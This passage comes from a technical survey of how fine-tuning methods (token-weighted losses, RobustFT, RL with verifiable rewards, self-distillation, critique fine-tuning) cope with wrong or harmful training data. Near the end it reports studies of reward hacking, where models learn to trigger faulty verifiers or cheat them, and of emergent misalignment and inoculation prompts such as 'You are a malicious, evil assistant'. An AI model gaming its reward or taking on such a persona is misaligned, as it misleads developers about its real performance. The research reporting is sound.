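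It is unlikely that 30% of the tokens in these datasets are wrong, so the method must train against a lot of correct text. Taheri and colleagues describe its effect as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the data too closely. With the 8B model, TruthfulQA and TydiQA account for about two thirds of the gain over ordinary SFT. The researchers also chose some settings using results on the same five tests. They report that the method works less well when there are few tokens to train against, so a developer with a short list of known errors can't expect the same gains.

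SCALE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, adjusts what the model has learned after training has finished. It begins with ordinary SFT using LoRA, which keeps what the model learns separate from the original parameters. If $h$ is the input to some part of the network, $W$ the original parameters and $\Delta W$ the change, the adjusted output is

$$Wh + \lambda\, \Delta W h.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this part works as SFT left it, and with $\lambda = 0$ it uses only the original parameters. A negative value reverses the change from SFT, and a value above 1 amplifies it. Small added components, called gates, compute a separate $\lambda$ for each token and each part of the network. SCALE trains the gates to make the model's predictions less spread out, as measured by entropy over the 100 most likely tokens.

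On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.9 after SFT, 37.5 after DFT and 43.6 after SCALE. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the averages were 20.0, 34.7 and 36.6. The comparison is biased towards SCALE because Li and colleagues tried 42 ranges for $\lambda$ and reported the one that scored best on the test questions. With a single range on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SCALE averaged 37.8 over three runs, compared with 32.3 for DFT, but that range probably came from the same search.

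Reversal helped in mathematics but not in programming. When Li and colleagues set all negative values of $\lambda$ to zero, the mathematics score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 37.1 to 20.1. The same restriction raised a 7B model's programming score from 49.8 to 52.6.

However, low entropy is a sign of confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong. In Li and colleagues' simplified analysis with two possible answers, reducing entropy makes the right answer more likely if the model already gives it the higher probability, and makes the wrong answer more likely if it doesn't. None of their experiments used deliberately wrong responses. The gates may therefore have improved performance in mathematics by reinforcing good tendencies the model already had, much as DFT does.

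### What no weight can supply

Weighting the loss only scales the gradients from text already in the training set. If no response mentions Burundi, no weighting will teach the model the country's capital. If every response about a subject gives the same wrong answer, a positive weight teaches that answer, and a weight of zero leaves the base model's answer unchanged. A negative weight shifts probability to other answers the model already rates as likely, which may also be wrong. Likewise, no weighting of short mathematical solutions could have taught Yu and colleagues' models the skills of checking and revising that they learned from long ones.

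Selection has the same limit within its pool, but a developer can enlarge the pool and search it for a missing subject. If the larger pool also lacks it, someone has to write new text. *RobustFT* has the model rewrite suspect responses. The model first answers each training question directly and then again after several rounds of reasoning and reflection. If these answers agree with the training response, the example counts as clean. Otherwise, the model answers once more with similar clean examples in the prompt, and a review step combines the results into a new response. The method then discards the half of the new responses in which the model was least confident.

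The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on five question-answering datasets in which 30, 50 or 70% of the responses were wrong. The table shows accuracy on two of them.

| Training | MMLU, 30% | MMLU, 50% | MMLU, 70% | ARC, 30% | ARC, 50% | ARC, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SFT | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 | 70.7 | 61.7 | 47.5 |
| RobustFT without the final selection | 65.7 | 65.1 | 64.6 | 83.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
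| RobustFT | 68.2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 84.1 |

RobustFT avoids nearly all the damage, even with 70% noise. But when it keeps all the rewritten responses, the model is hardly better than before training. The improvement appears only when the method discards half of them, so rewriting did not remove the need to select data.

The procedure also relies heavily on the answers the model already gives. A correct response that names Gitega as Burundi's capital would conflict with those answers, and the model might rewrite it to say Bujumbura. Still, a model's judgement of its data may be a little more useful than the paper concludes. The baseline in which the model only selects its training data beat SFT in nine of 15 settings and tied in one, though such judgement can't add facts that the model lacks.

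Selection has a clearer advantage when the problem lies in the dataset as a whole. If a set contains a thousand near-copies of one example, DFT gives each copy the weight it would have had alone. Each copy changes the model less as the model learns the example, but the copies still use up training time. Giving each copy a weight of 1/1000 would fix the imbalance, but finding the copies requires comparing examples with one another, as a diversity filter does. Balance between subjects likewise depends on how many examples each one has, which can't be determined from a token's probability.

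Token weights are better than data selection at keeping the good parts of a flawed response, but the flaw stays in the context. If a developer masks only "112" in the earlier solution with 17 × 6 = 112, the model still learns to write "224" after it. To avoid that, the developer has to mask or rewrite everything that follows from the mistake, or drop the solution.

### Costs and outside information

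The methods also differ in how much computation they add and in what they need besides the dataset and the base model.

| Method | What it changes | What else it needs | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | Graded token weights | Nothing | Almost none |
| Instruction modelling | Weight on the prompt | Nothing | Almost none |
| Token Cleaning | Token weights of 0 or 1 | Separate data for the reference model | 17–21% of SFT time |
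| Forgetting | Some negative token weights | Separate data for the reference model | 26–32% of SFT time |
| Holdout-based weights | Graded example weights | Trusted examples | 1.5% of SFT time |
| GRAPE | Response for each instruction | Several responses per instruction | Reading every response once |
| RobustFT | Text of suspect responses | Nothing | Several new answers per example |
| SCALE | Effect of SFT, after training | Nothing | 20–46 minutes on one GPU |

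The times for Token Cleaning come from Taheri and colleagues' version of it, in which the model ignores low-scoring tokens. A rough estimate for GRAPE uses the rule that reading a token takes a third as much compute as training on it. Scoring 1.03 million responses and training on 350,000 of them then takes as much compute as training on about 694,000. That is twice as much as training on 350,000 chosen at random, but a third less than training on all of them. Reducing weights in the loss doesn't save compute in this way, because training still processes every example.

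Holdout-based weighting takes little computation because people have already prepared the examples it relies on. It used 1,000 trusted solutions for GSM8K and 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. GRAPE relies on responses from other models and, in the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 data, also on the preferences used to decide which responses were good enough to include.

Outside information doesn't always help, though. Pang and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model on most tests, as the reference for cleaning the 3B model's data. The 3B model then scored 39.2 on TydiQA, compared with 52.6 when the reference was a briefly trained version of itself. Scores on three other tests differed by about a point or less.

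Any evidence that a filter uses could also set a weight in the loss. A developer who is 80% sure of a response could give it a weight of 0.8 instead of deciding whether to keep it. The practical limit is how often someone can collect the evidence. A program can read the model's own probabilities at every training step, but an expert will probably check each response only once, before training begins.

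## Do changes to training beyond the loss make bad examples less harmful?

Token weights change how strongly a model copies a response, but developers can also use the response in other ways. In reinforcement learning, it serves only as an answer key for grading the model's own attempts. In self-distillation and critique fine-tuning, developers put the response in the prompt, and the model learns from text generated with that response as context.

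### A wrong answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a problem and a reference answer. The model writes several attempts, and a program called a verifier gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, a widely used version, then computes an advantage for each attempt $i$ from its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

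The mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at the same problem. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the answer key wrongly lists Lyon as the capital of France, and the model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.01. If the model makes eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that none of them is "Lyon", in which case all the rewards are zero and the model doesn't change. If one attempt is "Lyon", its advantage is 2.6 and that of each other attempt is −0.4, so training makes the error more likely. If each answer is treated as one token, the average upward push on the score of "Lyon" is about 0.03, compared with 0.99 under SFT and 0.01 under DFT. This protection has the same drawback as DFT's. If the key correctly lists Gitega as the capital of Burundi but the model almost always answers "Bujumbura", the model rarely gets a reward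 to learn from.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference answer inactive if the model can't produce it and active if it can. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems after replacing 10 to 90% of the reference answers. For inactive noise they used strings that the model was unlikely to write, and for active noise they used wrong answers that the model had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, on which the model scored 24.8 before this training. "Relabelled" refers to their remedy, described below.

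| Wrong answers | Inactive | Inactive, relabelled | Active | Active, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With 90% inactive noise, only 80 problems had a usable answer, yet the model gained more than 11 points. Much of the improvement from this kind of training therefore seems to require very few correct answers. With 90% active noise, the model ended up worse than before training.

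Early in training, accuracy on the mislabelled problems rises along with accuracy on the others, because all problems share the same parameters. The remedy relies on this rise. After a few epochs, it replaces a reference answer with the model's own most common answer if that answer has been becoming more common and was also the most common one in earlier epochs. In the experiment with 50% active noise, more than 90% of the answers it adopted were correct. Like RobustFT's rewriting, the method works only where the model already tends towards the correct answer. The proof that correct answers emerge assumes that the model starts out preferring the correct answer to the wrong reference, which is true for Paris but not for Gitega.

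Yang and colleagues also trained the model without an answer key, rewarding attempts that agreed with the majority of its own answers. It scored 36.9, slightly more than with either kind of half-wrong key. A standard filter for noisy labels, which keeps the examples with the smallest loss, lowered the score under active noise to 18.1. In reinforcement learning, a small loss often means that all attempts got the same reward, so the filter kept the problems the model could learn least from.

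### Why some studies find tolerance and others find damage

Several earlier studies had concluded that reinforcement learning hardly needs correct answers. In one, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on only wrong answers came within 5% of the same model trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had more than one valid answer, and in other cases the checking program had missed that two notations meant the same thing. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers and GPT-5 to compare them, and removed 16.4% of the dataset, which left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

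Training on these wrong answers lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, compared with training on correct answers. Rewarding the model for putting its final answer in a box, right or wrong, worked at least as well as training on the wrong answers. The wrong answers had come from the same model, so it could easily reproduce them (active noise, in Yang and colleagues' terms), and its average reward during training was 149% higher than with the correct answers.

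Zhu and Kang then tried five refinements of GRPO on data with 50% wrong answers. One corrects for the noise rate, and the researchers gave it the true rate. None improved on plain GRPO by more than two points across all benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO on clean data.

Zhu and Kang's last experiment used mistakes that people had made in BIRD, a collection of questions with matching database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and corrected 372. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected set than after training on the original. This is unusually direct evidence for the value of curation, because the questions, the models and the algorithm stayed the same.

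Wrong answers thus did more harm here than in Yu and colleagues' SFT experiment, where training on wrong solutions lowered performance by about one point. The models and data differ, but a plausible reason is that a wrong solution consists mostly of sound steps, which the model learns during SFT along with the mistake. A wrong reference answer has no sound part, and it determines which of the model's attempts count as good.

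Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and explain most of the conflicts between them by the type of error. Suppose the verifier rewards a share $\rho^+$ of wrong attempts and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, but is otherwise random. If $r^*$ is the reward that an attempt deserves, the expected reward is

$$\rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*.$$

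Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant $\rho^+$, so the errors only scale the signal. If the verifier flips 40% of all rewards, they scale it by 0.2. For such symmetric flips, this factor equals the one in the noise-tolerance theorem for two labels. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8 to 72.0 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9 without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, so the formula doesn't guarantee that training will work.

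Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far worse. In another study, a model reached only 0.6% accuracy when the verifier accepted any attempt containing the word "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. A model trained against a language-model judge that too readily rewarded openings typical of reasoning learned to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Verifiers that follow fixed rules tend to make the less dangerous mistake of rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct.

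The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong reference answers was to check the answers again. Reinforcement learning reduces the work of curation because nobody has to write or check whole solutions. It still requires a short answer for each problem and a verifier, and both need more care than a response in an SFT dataset. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used a Qwen model.

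### Which SFT loss prepares a model for reinforcement learning?

Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning, so they care about the score after both. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* compares SFT losses by that score. The researchers trained models on about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles, using many of the losses discussed earlier, and then gave every model the same GRPO training.

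The ranking of the losses changed considerably after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, cross-entropy restricted to tokens above a probability threshold was the best loss after SFT but the worst after reinforcement learning, below ordinary SFT. A loss of the same form had done very well in Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, which stopped after SFT. One possible reason for the change is that reinforcement learning itself makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, so a loss that does the same beforehand adds little and may leave fewer alternatives to explore.

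The paper's own method, PEAR, weights a token by what comes after it. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_\beta$ the model that wrote the training responses. In a response of $T$ tokens, token $t$ gets the weight

$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})},$$

with $\gamma = 0.999$. The weight is low if the trained model would be unlikely to continue as the training response does. During reinforcement learning it would rarely reach that continuation, so a token that leads there is less useful to learn.

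On mathematics tests, average accuracy after both stages was 4 to 6 points higher with PEAR than with ordinary SFT for three models, and 25 points higher for a fourth, which had previously been trained on another model's outputs. PEAR also scored higher than DFT on three tests after reinforcement learning. A version of PEAR that weighted each token by its own ratio, instead of the ratios of later tokens, did worse than SFT for three of four model sizes.

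The best loss therefore depends on whether reinforcement learning follows, and DFT's large gains in mathematics may not last. However, the experiments don't test tolerance of errors, because a program had verified every solution in the main datasets. PEAR's formula also offers little protection against an isolated mistake. If "Lyon" is the last token, its weight is 1 because there are no later tokens to affect it. The method limits each ratio for stability, so one unlikely word can lower the weights of the tokens before it by only about 8%.

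One variant trained the model against solutions that a program had found to be wrong, which made up half of the training data. It did better still after reinforcement learning. As with PoFT's reversed loss, bad examples became useful once they had been identified as bad.

### Restating the response

Self-distillation trains a model on its own version of a response. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) introduced the method. Before training, the model sees the instruction and the given response, with the request "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." Simple rules check the result, and ordinary SFT follows. Avoiding unfamiliar wording is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The rewriting removes many of the unlikely tokens that DFT would discount, but the content still comes from the reference. *Continually Post-training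 Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) describes a recent variant that instructs the model to keep the same final answer, so a rewrite that follows the instruction repeats any error in that answer.

Newer methods use the model's probabilities instead of a written rewrite. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the reference response in its prompt, while another, the student, sees only the question. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. If the teacher gives token $i$ the probability $q_i$ and the student gives it $p_i$, the push on the token's score is

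$$q_i - p_i.$$

SFT is the special case in which $q_i$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. When a teacher spreads its probability over several wordings, training doesn't push the student's probability for all but one of them toward zero.

Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, apply this along the reference response, a method they call Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD). At positions where the teacher gave the reference token a probability below 0.85, the teacher's average was 0.55, compared with 0.86 for students trained with GCD and 0.94 for those trained with SFT. They trained four models on four tasks that the models could already partly do, and each model's average score was 0.6 to 1.8 points higher with GCD than with SFT. GCD would push a student towards a wrong reference somewhat less strongly than SFT would, but the teacher's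 prompt tells it to repeat the response, so the teacher would mostly repeat the error.

In the on-policy form, the student writes its own attempt and the teacher judges each token. The reference then affects training only indirectly, with consequences much like those of reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues compared both forms on questions about news that appeared after the models' pretraining. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

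| Model | Untrained | SFT | On-policy self-distillation | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 1.5 | 36.8 | 10.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.0 | 35.5 | 7.8 | 38.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 48.3 | 5.8 | 45.8 |

The on-policy student's early attempts were mostly wrong, and it learned few of the new facts from a teacher's comments on the wrong ones. This is the Gitega problem again, but here all the references were correct.

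The on-policy form does tolerate wrong references for problems that a model can partly solve. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) had a larger model write a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem in a mathematics set. They then trained Qwen models with four billion parameters using either the correct or the incorrect solutions. The table gives the change in average accuracy from the untrained model, for text problems and for problems with images.

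| Method | Solutions | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Correct | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| SFT | Incorrect | +0.56 | +0.93 |
| Self-distillation | Correct | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| Self-distillation | Incorrect | +1.95 | +2.98 |

Self-distillation gained the same from correct and incorrect solutions on text problems, and slightly less from incorrect ones on image problems. Radevski and colleagues conclude that SFT needs correct solutions, but only their results on image problems support this. On text problems, SFT did six points better with incorrect solutions.

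To explain the tolerance, they compared the updates that different solutions produce on the same attempt. Replacing only the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one hardly changed the direction of the update (a cosine of 0.98 or 0.99, where 1 means identical). The final answer has very few tokens, and 69% of the attempts reached the length limit before stating one. The wrong solutions were also probably near misses, because the larger model had solved each problem at least once. These reasons would not apply to a question whose whole answer is the name of a city.

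The reference may matter even less than these results suggest. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to a different problem. Averaged over three competition tests, Qwen3-8B scored 20.4 before training, 31.1 after training with the matching solutions and 41.4 with the unrelated ones. Physics solutions worked much less well than mathematical ones, so the teacher's prompt still mattered. But if a solution to another problem works as well as the matching one, much of the gain must come from the style of reasoning that the example prompts, and a mistake in the example can do little harm.

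Self-distillation therefore reduces the need to check reasoning when the model already has most of the skill. For new facts, the reference answers still have to be right, as in SFT. Methods meant to correct answers use another source of information. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), for example, a verifier marks the model's attempt as right or wrong. The model then rephrases the attempt or starts again, and only revisions that pass the verifier enter the training data.

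### Criticising the response

Critique fine-tuning puts the question and the flawed response in the prompt and trains the model to write a critique. The loss covers only the critique, so the mistake is no longer a target. The experiments with scrambled instructions suggested that noise in the prompt does much less harm than noise in the response.

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) used 50,000 questions from WebInstruct, a collection drawn from educational websites. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and judged about 44% of the responses wrong. The paper compared critique fine-tuning with three kinds of SFT. Two of these also used GPT-4o, one to pick out correct responses and the other to write new ones. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

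| Training | DeepSeekMath-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| SFT, original responses | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| SFT, responses judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| SFT, GPT-4o's responses | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| Critiques | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on critiques beat filtering by 6 to 17 points, although GPT-4o supplied the judgements for both. Filtering uses those judgements only to keep or discard examples, while a critique also explains what is wrong and often why. Comparing critiques with GPT-4o's own responses is a fairer test of the method, because both approaches train on text written by a stronger model. Critiques led by 3.5 to 11.8 points in that comparison. Their length explains little of the lead, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 55.2 when trained on shorter critiques.

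The quality of the original responses mattered less for critique training than for SFT. Across three source datasets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 35.1 and 47.3 after SFT and between 53.2 and 57.1 after critique training. WebInstruct, the worst source for SFT, was the best for critique training.

The quality of the critic mattered more. The score fell from 57.1 to 52.0 when the critiques came from the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%, so the critic also adds noise. Having the model criticise and revise its own answers did worse than having it answer directly, because it missed real errors and objected to correct solutions. Critique fine-tuning spares developers from cleaning the responses, but only if they have a critic that is stronger in the subject than the model they are training.

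### Examples of harmful conduct

From some bad examples, a model can learn a way of behaving as well as a wrong answer. A model trained on code with deliberate security flaws may start to give malicious replies to questions that have nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Giving individual tokens less weight in the loss is a poor defence against this, since most tokens of insecure code are ordinary code.

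*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a remedy that keeps the harmful responses but changes the prompt. Developers add an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to each insecure example during training and leave it out afterward. Because the instruction calls for the harmful response, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it behaves without that instruction.

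The formula for the push suggests why this could work. Suppose a harmful token has a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary prompt and 0.60 after the malicious one. The malicious prompt then reduces the push towards that token from 0.99 to 0.40, and part of what the model learns stays tied to that prompt. In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues accordingly predict that prompts which bring out the bad behaviour more strongly before training will suppress it better afterwards. Developers can therefore compare many candidate prompts without training a model for each.

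Inoculated models rarely show the harmful trait by default, but they have still learned it. In the experiment with insecure code, the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the malicious behaviour back. Prompts that only mentioned writing code also did so to some degree, even "You write secure code". A user could send such a prompt without bad intent.

The method also depends on the model acting out the behaviour the prompt asks for. In tests for the follow-up *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), the prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour such as bad medical advice, possibly because the untrained model refused. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

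Preventative steering applies a similar idea inside the network. Researchers find a persona vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that goes with a trait such as malice. They add this vector while the model trains on the harmful data and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training builds less of it into the parameters. As with an inoculation prompt, researchers must know which trait to guard against.

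If a developer can find the harmful examples, removing them is simpler than changing the training, and it leaves no hidden trait that could return. Even a few harmful examples can matter. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, six models were trained on solutions of which 1.2% cheated the verifier. During later reinforcement learning, two models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Keeping only the solutions that had truly succeeded removed the problem.

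Inoculation is more useful when the same responses teach something good and something bad, such as working code written carelessly, because removing them would lose the good too. It requires someone to describe the fault in the examples rather than sort them, so it is unsuitable for mistakes nobody has noticed, such as a wrong capital somewhere in a large dataset.
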